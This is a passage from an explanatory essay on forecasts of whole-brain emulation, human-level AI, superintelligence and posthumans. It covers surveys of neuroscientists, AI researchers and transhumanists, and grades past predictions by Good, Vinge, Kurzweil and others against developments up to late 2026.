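Researchers at MIT came closer the same year by attaching electronic devices about 10 micrometres across to immune cells and injecting them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the bloodstream to an inflamed part of the brain, where infrared light from outside the skull powered them to stimulate nearby neurons. The experiment suggests that brain implants may not always require surgery. But the devices could not record from neurons, send data out or control where they went. Kurzweil's timetable leaves little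 more than a decade to turn something like this into a safe two-way connection for healthy people.

### What AI could speed up

AI has already removed much of the most expensive work in mapping brains. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing software's mistakes. Google's tracing system PATHFINDER has since cut the human checking by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. On the Trust's figures, that would reduce the cost of checking to roughly $90–260 million. Schons now thinks the whole mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, partly because of a method that swells brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show its connections.

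AI could plausibly double the pace of mapping. That would be enough to bring the neuron-count date forward to about 2062, if the number of neurons mapped doubled every two years instead of every 4.3. AI might also learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, and emulating large brains depends most on this step. It would first need good examples, which researchers can get only by recording neurons in living animals and then mapping the same brains.

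Schons doubts that the gains will multiply, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. The Wellcome estimate for the mouse assumed 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take 60,000 microscopes of the same speed. AI could help design faster microscopes, but somebody would still have to build them and prepare the tissue.

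*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations could arrive early enough to make the development of superintelligence safer. They will come too late if solving the neuroscience requires superintelligent machines.

AI has helped implants most with decoding. The speech systems use language models to guess which words a patient meant, so they can do more with the same few hundred electrodes. This works because language is predictable, but it adds little to the information that passes between the brain and the computer. AI could also design better electrodes and test them in simulation. However, scar tissue can form around an implant over months or years, and surgeons would need evidence of long-term safety before they could reasonably offer one to a healthy person, who can already use a phone instead.

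## Surveys of experts and of transhumanists

Most forecasts of brain emulation come from people who work on it or hope to benefit from it. Neuroscientists in general have less reason to want an early date. In 2024, one team asked several hundred of them when they expected emulation to arrive.

### Neuroscientists on copying a brain

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed two groups. The first consisted of researchers who had published on the physical traces of memories, and 33 of them replied. The second consisted of people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational neuroscience, and 279 of them replied. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of three species. These are the median answers:

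| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The definition required an emulation to reproduce the internal causal structure of a particular brain so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. The generic human emulation that Schons expects by the late 2040s might not qualify, which could explain a little of the gap between his date and theirs.

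The date for human emulation is approximate because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Anyone thinking of a year between about 2110 and 2137 would have picked 2125. If confidence rises steadily between the dates in the table, the median neuroscientist gives human emulation about a 14 per cent chance by 2080 and about a 30 per cent chance by 2100. Sandberg's model gave a 60 per cent chance by 2080.

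Only 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group replied. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered a payment, so probably few people replied because they were interested in uploading. One of the three researchers who ran the survey works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which is concerned with preserving people after death. If that affected the results, it probably made the dates earlier.

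Only about a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. Most respondents therefore disagree with Kurzweil about when people will be able to upload a mind, not about whether they ever will.

But some of their answers are hard to reconcile. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine having a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings of its cells. The median respondent gave a 62 per cent chance that this would be enough, even in theory, for an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. Yet the median respondent was 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2200. It seems likelier that people answered the two questions separately, without comparing them, than that they expected engineers to have even better data by then. In their comments, some described their views about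 how memories are stored as "wild speculation".

### AI researchers and the wording of the question

Researchers have surveyed AI specialists much more often. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when they expected a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the combined median dates as 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

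Enthusiasts were over-represented among the respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, while only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in the field. According to AI Impacts, 65 per cent of the people approached from that conference replied, compared with 10 per cent of those from a Greek AI association. The conference group's median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, ten years before the Greek group's. Their median dates for a 90 per cent chance were 28 years apart.

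*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found the same pattern in a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others and were more certain of them. Across all three conferences, the median respondent expected an even chance that machines could do 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99 per cent within 50. A forecast of when machines will do "most" work can therefore differ by decades from a forecast of when they will do nearly all of it.

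The largest of these surveys reached far beyond the enthusiasts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. They asked about two events:

- *High-level machine intelligence*, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. From 1,714 answers, the combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.
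- *Full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. From 774 answers, the combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and 50 per cent by 2116.

In both cases the question was when this would be feasible, not when employers would replace people. To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's forecasts and averaged the curves.

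The 69-year gap between the two forecasts makes little sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, and the second event should come no later than the first. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. One possible reason is that respondents to the second question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought machines would be among the last to master. Someone who has just pictured a difficult job in detail may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

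The form of the question affected the forecasts even when the event stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach a stated percentage, and the other half gave the chance that the event would happen by a stated year. The first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The neuroscientists answered in the first form, so if the effect is similar for brain emulation, the other form would have put their median date for emulating a human brain even later than 2125.

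The responses may also be unrepresentative. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) noted that only 15 per cent of those invited had taken part, and suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. This makes bias in traits they could check, such as job and nationality, less likely, but it doesn't rule out bias in opinions about AI.

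Forecasts differ greatly by nationality. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes an earlier survey, from 2016, to which 352 of 1,634 researchers replied. Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence 44 years before North Americans did. Seniority and number of citations did not predict people's dates, although one would expect the most accomplished researchers to lean noticeably one way if expertise brought people closer to the truth.

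The dates have also moved a great deal, in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when people who had answered in 2016 were surveyed again in 2019, their combined date for a 50 per cent chance moved from 2062 to 2076. In the larger surveys, the corresponding date was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys and gave people good reason to change their minds, but the change also means that the earlier respondents had not foreseen how well such systems would work.

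### From human-level machines to superhuman ones

Most of these questions concern machines that match or somewhat outperform people, but a posthuman would have to far exceed us. Grace and colleagues also asked how soon AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. By that estimate, if high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2047, superintelligence is somewhat more likely than not by 2077.

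The survey also described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The survey therefore gives some support to the view that posthumans will arrive in the twenty-first century, if a machine counts as a posthuman, but not much to the idea that the change will be sudden.

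In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence directly about superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition, and 80 replied. About two-thirds expected it in more than 25 years, and a quarter said never. Etzioni presented this as evidence against alarm, but "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 3045, so it is consistent with both Kurzweil's forecast and Pearce's.

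A machine would also have to be conscious to count as a posthuman for Pearce. Most AI researchers seem to find machine consciousness more plausible than he does. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cites a survey in which 582 of them estimated when AI systems might have subjective experience. The median estimates were a 25 per cent chance by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. These respondents have no special expertise in consciousness, though, so their answers do little to settle Pearce's argument about binding.

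### The latest panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, together with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. For this panel, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

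1. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same overall probability and a median date of 2047.

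The experts' answers imply only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and the overall chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 2058. The panel also has to agree that AGI has arrived, which could happen some time after it does.

Volunteers on the forecasting platform Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033, on a question with nearly 2,000 responses. To count as AGI, a system must meet four conditions, which include passing a long Turing test and assembling a complicated model car. These conditions cover much less than every office job in the economy, although the model car requires physical skills that the panel's definition leaves out. According to *Futures with Digital Minds*, the Metaculus median fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in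 June 2025. It has stayed roughly the same since.

The panel came closest to asking about a posthuman condition when it asked about AI's overall effect by 2040. Respondents placed this effect on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11 per cent, and the superforecasters 8.5 per cent. Both groups thought AI was most likely to have an effect as large as electricity's. A change as large as the rise of humans might not produce posthumans, but it is hard to see how they could become common without one.

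*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that its experts disagree widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median estimate of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 was 60 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at about 30 per cent or less.

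The experts' forecast for software already looks cautious. In spring 2026, their median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. This is a small hint that the panel's forecasts for AI are more likely to be too late than too early, but one result can't establish that the panel is badly calibrated, and this one doesn't concern a date decades away.

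### What transhumanists have told pollsters

There is no good survey of when transhumanists expect posthumans to exist. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that the vast majority of them expected superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within a hundred years, but this was his own report of opinion in the movement. The polls provide only indirect evidence of that opinion.

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times. Hughes writes in *H+ and Religion* (2007) that more than 1,100 people responded to its surveys in 2004 and 2005, which mainly covered their attitudes and religious beliefs. One aim was to find ten statements that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists.

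The Association's third survey, in January 2008, did include a question about timing. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008) reports that almost a third of respondents agreed that "emerging technologies will cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds, a critic of the movement, was surprised that so many people would promote technologies they expected to be disastrous. Perhaps some who agreed took "cataclysmic" to mean only very large. Some who expected a pleasant singularity by 2040 may have disagreed because of that word, so the figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many expected a singularity.

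The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies later reused the statement with the date changed to 2050. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, found that 52 per cent of self-described supporters of singularitarianism agreed with it, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. Nearly half of the supporters thus rejected an abrupt change by mid-century, or at least a cataclysmic one. Hughes concluded that it wasn't clear what they meant by the singularity.

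In July 2012, 818 people answered a larger poll over nine days. Hank Pellissier, who ran it for the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier 2012) reports that 56.5 per cent chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity", while 25.8 per cent thought humans would progress slowly. Most of the others expected people to spread through the solar system or the galaxy, and a few expected extinction. The majority's answer is consistent with Bostrom's impression, but the period runs from 2062 to 2112, so not all of these answers count as predictions for this century.

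The poll's respondents were also clearly self-selected. Pellissier found them through a transhumanist magazine and the social media followers of well-known transhumanists. About 90 per cent were men, and more than half were under 30. The editor of Kurzweil's news site declined to link to the poll, partly because of concerns about its method.

Their favourite way of extending life was to have a record of their minds uploaded into a cyborg, which just over half found very appealing, according to Pellissier's *"MindFile-Uploaded-into-Cyborg" is our Favorite Life-Extending Option* (2012). This presumably requires a faithful emulation of the brain, in which case most neuroscientists would expect all of these respondents to die before it was available.

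Readers of the Institute's website were more sceptical in a 2009 poll. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* reports that only 6 per cent considered a singularity before mid-century certain and about one in ten chose a thousand-year lifespan. But the polling software distorted the percentages, so they are rough at best and a weak forecast of radical life extension.

People on internet forums that discuss AI have given dates for the singularity, though many would not call themselves transhumanists. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reports medians of 2035 for AGI and between 2038 and 2039 for the singularity among users of the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2023, users of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, gave 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity. The LessWrong median for the singularity in 2011 was 2080, forty years later than the 2023 figure, and the middle half of the answers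 ran from 2050 to 2150.

### The gap between machines and uploads

The table compares the neuroscientists' date for human emulation, 2125, with the dates for AI. The last column shows how many years earlier each AI date is.

| Forecast | Event | Even chance by | Years before human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI that meets four conditions | 2033 | 92 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 78 |
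| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI for non-physical work, agreed by most of the panel | About 2058, allowing for the chance that it never happens this century | 67 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 | 9 |

In most of these figures, human-level machines arrive well within this century and uploaded people arrive after it. Replacing human-level machines with superintelligence, at around 2077, would narrow the gap to about fifty years. The comparison is fragile, because the last row describes almost the same machine differently and the gap nearly disappears.

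The forecasts also come from separate groups of people, and the AI researchers were not asked about brain emulation. A few people might become posthuman through implants or drugs before anyone emulates a brain, but the first emulation might not count as posthuman until engineers had improved it.

A deeper difficulty in comparing the two dates is that a machine better than people at every task would also be better at neuroscience. If it arrives in 2047, the neuroscientists' median date for an emulation would still be 78 years away. Some of them may have thought that living tissue would slow the work however clever the researchers were. Others may have assumed that people would still be doing the research, since the question about dates included no assumption about AI.

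If they all assumed ordinary human research, even a modest speed-up would change the date considerably. Here is the effect of research running faster from 2047 onwards:

| Speed of research after 2047 | Median date for human emulation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2125 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2099 |
| Twice as fast | 2086 |
| Ten times as fast | About 2055 |

A speed-up of one and a half times would therefore be enough to move the median into this century. If the argument for an intelligence explosion is right, progress would speed up roughly tenfold, and AI researchers gave that argument about even odds. But this calculation counts the same progress twice if many neuroscientists already allowed for help from AI. It also assumes that every part of the work is equally easy to speed up, and laboratory work is probably harder.

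AGI as the panel defines it would help less than the table implies, because the definition covers only non-physical work. It could design experiments and analyse the results, but people or robots would have to run them. To separate these possibilities, a pollster could ask neuroscientists for two dates, one if machines take over most research by 2050 and one if they don't.

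## How past forecasts have fared

Some forecasts of superhuman machines are now old enough to check. Most forecasts of altered humans are too vague to check or are about dates still decades away, although Kurzweil made a few for dates that have passed.

### Good, Vinge and the receding date

I. J. Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended. His definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and even the best systems of 2026 do not, so he was at least 26 years too early. But he claimed only that it was more likely than not, so this one miss is weak evidence that he was overconfident.

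Vinge's forecast is harder to score. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 as that period ended, was clearly not superhuman in all areas. But he predicted only the means to create such an intelligence, and if today's methods lead to one within a few years, people could reasonably say the means existed by about 2023. His outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

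In a footnote written around 2007, Bostrom remarked that the expected date of the singularity "has receded at a rate of roughly one year per year". He cited Good's and Vinge's forecasts and Kurzweil's date of 2045. The table also includes Kurzweil's earlier forecast of a human-level machine.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | 2000 | 35 |
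| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Kurzweil, human-level machine | 1999 | 2029 | 30 |
| Kurzweil, singularity | 2005 | 2045 | 40 |

Between 1965 and 2005 the predicted date moved by 45 years, slightly more than one year for each year that passed. But by 2045 Kurzweil expects machines to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is far more than Good or Vinge required. The machine he predicts for 2029 is a closer match. If we use that date instead, the prediction moved by 29 years between 1965 and 1999, a little less than one year per year, so Bostrom's remark still holds.

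Three forecasters are a small sample, but a larger collection supports the same conclusion. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 public predictions of human-level AI. The year of a prediction and the wait it implied were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13. If forecasters had been closing in on a fixed date, later predictions would have implied shorter waits. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the dataset can't show much about longer periods.

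The pattern has not held since. Kurzweil has kept both his dates. If they had kept receding by a year per year, he would now be forecasting a human-level machine for 2056 and the singularity for 2066. He might just be stubborn, but other people's dates have moved closer. On LessWrong, for example, the median date for the singularity moved forty years earlier between 2011 and 2023. Bostrom's own early forecast could also still come true. In *How long before superintelligence?*, first published in 1998, he argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, or by about 2033.

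A receding date was never a strong argument that the event was far off. Forecasters can keep postponing something until shortly before it happens.

### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than anyone else in this debate. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made ten years earlier in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong, according to *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a post by the futurist Andy Hines. That puts 86 per cent in the top two grades. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier review in which he gave 102 of 108 predictions one of those two grades.

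Futurists tend to grade their own forecasts generously. Hines gave 88 per cent of his forecasts for 2025 one of the top two grades.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions for 2009 in a book by Ray Kurzweil into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through them in random order and rated each on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, from a volunteering website, rated the same predictions more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

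| Who graded | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | The same predictions | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The software engineer Dan Luu, an even harsher grader, checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited to support the figure of 86 per cent, and found 7 per cent of them accurate. He was strict with others too, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's score was ordinary for a famous futurist.

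The scores differ this much partly because the predictions are hard to count. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that most roads would stay the same. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that Kurzweil uses words loosely, calling a technology "common" once people can buy it, whether or not many do.

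Some of his misses can't be disputed in that way. The New Atlantis, discussing a review in Forbes, cited his claim that progress in computing would have brought continued economic expansion by 2009, a year in which world output shrank.

Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because most of the predictions were specific and could have failed in many ways. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair, but Kurzweil's accuracy fell from 42 per cent at ten years to 24 per cent at twenty, which is a bad sign for his 2045 forecast, made forty years ahead.

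The scores also don't show how much Kurzweil's accuracy varied by subject. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. One reader who looked over his predictions for 2019 thought those about software had held up much better than those about hardware and biology. Good speech recognition and translation apps had arrived only in the previous few years, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating from the methods of the time. The predictions about virtual reality did very badly. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images so realistic that people might not know whether the other person was in the room.

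Hardware was late too. Kurzweil expected a computer costing about $6,000 in today's money to perform 20 million billion calculations a second by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 and managed about 11 trillion, less than a thousandth of the predicted speed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because graphics cards offered much more computing power for the money. Five good ones would have cost about $6,000 and, at low precision, reached about a fortieth of the predicted speed.

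Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 looks more likely to come true than his average score would suggest. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's version of the test involves interviews lasting hours, so this result doesn't settle whether he is right, but he has about three years left.

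### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil might be unusual among forecasters. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

They tested two popular suspicions. One is that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, close enough to attract interest but too far off for anyone to check the forecast during the forecaster's career. They found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

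Armstrong's method may exaggerate how much forecasts cluster around twenty years. If someone says that AI will come within forty years and Armstrong reads this as a range, the midpoint is twenty years away. AI Impacts instead recorded when each person implied that AI would become more likely than not, which moved the median from 2030 to 2037. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all looked at least thirty years ahead, so none of them fits the twenty-year stereotype.

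The other suspicion is that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the suspicion were right, older forecasters should also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). Forecasts of AI therefore don't support Fuller's complaint that transhumanists expect the posthuman era within their own lifetimes.

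Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and amateurs make indistinguishable predictions, came from misreading a spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Good and Kurzweil were among those counted as both experts and amateurs.

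Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong reanalysed the data with the forecasters properly sorted. The habit of predicting AI a couple of decades away was real, but it was strongest among enthusiasts. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence put AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else.

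Public predictions are also a biased sample of opinion, since people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later than public predictions did. A 1973 survey was much more cautious than the famous failed predictions of the period. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists when machines would reach human level. According to a summary quoted by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, almost all of them expected it to take more than twenty years, with opinion roughly divided between twenty years, fifty years (2023) and longer.

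Armstrong and Sotala gave a reason to distrust all such dates. People forecast steady work fairly well, because they can see how fast it is going, but they are very bad at forecasting insights. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They asked how anyone could estimate when it would be proved, and guessed from its age that "it probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved".

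### The sceptics' forecasts

Quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He agreed that Kurzweil's future was compatible with the known laws of physics. But if forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI would take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", although he allowed for surprises. He wasn't convinced that the singularity would arrive even by 2300.

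Aaronson's main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to settle first. He compared AI to great mathematical problems such as Fermat's Last Theorem, where even the best mathematicians could not say how far away a proof was. This argument supports giving no date rather than a late one. Yudkowsky made this objection in the comments, writing that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off, and that powered flight had still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. Yudkowsky also dismissed Moore's law as useless for predicting AI, which looks like a mistake now that so much progress has come from training larger models with more computing power.

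Aaronson now writes very differently. In September 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described getting help from GPT-5 with a proof in his own field. Its first answer was wrong, but he explained why, and after a few more attempts it gave him something useful, much as a graduate student might. He thought GPT-5 almost certainly could not write a whole research paper.

Eight months later, an OpenAI model solved a central problem in geometry. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that if you draw *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, explains that the model found arrangements in which the number grows faster than Erdős had thought possible. The improvement was minuscule at first, but the mathematician Will Sawin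 soon enlarged it. In *On hope*, a post from June, Aaronson answered readers who denied that AI had solved the problem. His reference to the possible last days of human relevance shows that he no longer thinks in terms of millennia.

Hanson made his estimate more methodically, by asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Typical answers were 5 to 10 per cent. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and in 2012 he concluded that about half of the subfields would need that long. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that only one researcher had noticed any acceleration.

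The weak point is the assumption that progress will continue at the same speed. Suppose that from 1992 to 2012 a subfield covered 5 per cent of the distance. At a constant pace it would finish in 2392, but if its progress doubled every twenty years, it would finish in about 2078. The timing was also unlucky, because within two months of Hanson's post a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field changed its methods.

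The answers also depended heavily on who was asked. A larger survey in 2016 implied only about 36 years by the same arithmetic. But Hanson still thought human-level AI was a century away, or perhaps several, when Bergal (2019) interviewed him.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), changed his mind more openly. In that book he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. He still thought human-level machines were possible but very distant. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that some of his core beliefs had collapsed. He thought AI might soon eclipse humanity and become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, and the prospect depressed him every day.

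Armstrong himself predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he admits that he no longer stood by that date when he added it to his database.

### AI at the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

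AI is less impressive at ordinary paid work, though it is improving fast. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often they do at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

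Strictly speaking, the sceptics' dates have not been proved wrong, because an agent that fails on most freelance projects isn't a human-level worker. But Hanson's method implied that between 2012 and 2026 a typical subfield would cover only another 3.5 to 7 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, and AI has clearly advanced further than that.

How badly each forecaster did still depends on when human-level AI arrives. The next table compares their predictions with two possible dates, 2033 (the recent median on Metaculus) and 2100.

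| Forecaster | Predicted wait | Actual wait if it comes in 2033 | Actual wait if it comes in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | 35 years at most | 68 years | 135 years |
| Vinge, 1993 | 30 years | 40 years | 107 years |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 30 years | 34 years | 101 years |
| Aaronson, 2008 | Many centuries or millennia | 25 years | 92 years |
| Hanson, 2012 | 200 to 400 years | 21 years | 88 years |

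If human-level AI arrives in 2033, Good will have been wrong by a factor of two and Hanson by a factor of nine or more. If it arrives in 2100, Hanson's lower figure will have been proportionally the closest guess in the table. These figures slightly understate the errors of Good and Vinge, who were predicting something beyond human level. Kurzweil's 2029 will be closer in years than Hanson's earliest date, 2212, unless human-level AI arrives after about 2120, which few people who follow the field now expect.

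Shorter-range forecasts of AI have also done reasonably well. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says that his method worked better than he had expected. However, he is judging his own forecast, and it is much easier to forecast five years ahead than forty.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

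Some technology executives now describe the singularity as already under way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described a gradual process in which AI helps researchers build better AI and people quickly treat each new wonder as routine. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that we had entered the singularity, without defining the term.

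In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to both claims. He complains that neither man has said what he means by the Singularity, and argues that it hasn't arrived under any of several definitions. People can still switch AI systems off, so technology hasn't escaped human control. Nobody has merged with AI through a brain interface, which is what Kurzweil has in mind, and nobody has built Good's ultraintelligent machine. Marcus had earlier bet on whether AI could do ten difficult things, and by his count it could do no more than two.

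He made that count before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he judges forecasts strictly, but he is right that neither Kurzweil's definition nor Good's has been met. Altman's is much easier to meet because AI already does much of the work of AI research, though its effect on the overall pace remains unclear. A singularity in Altman's sense could also be well under way without any posthumans existing, unless the machines themselves count as posthuman.

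### Dates for altered humans

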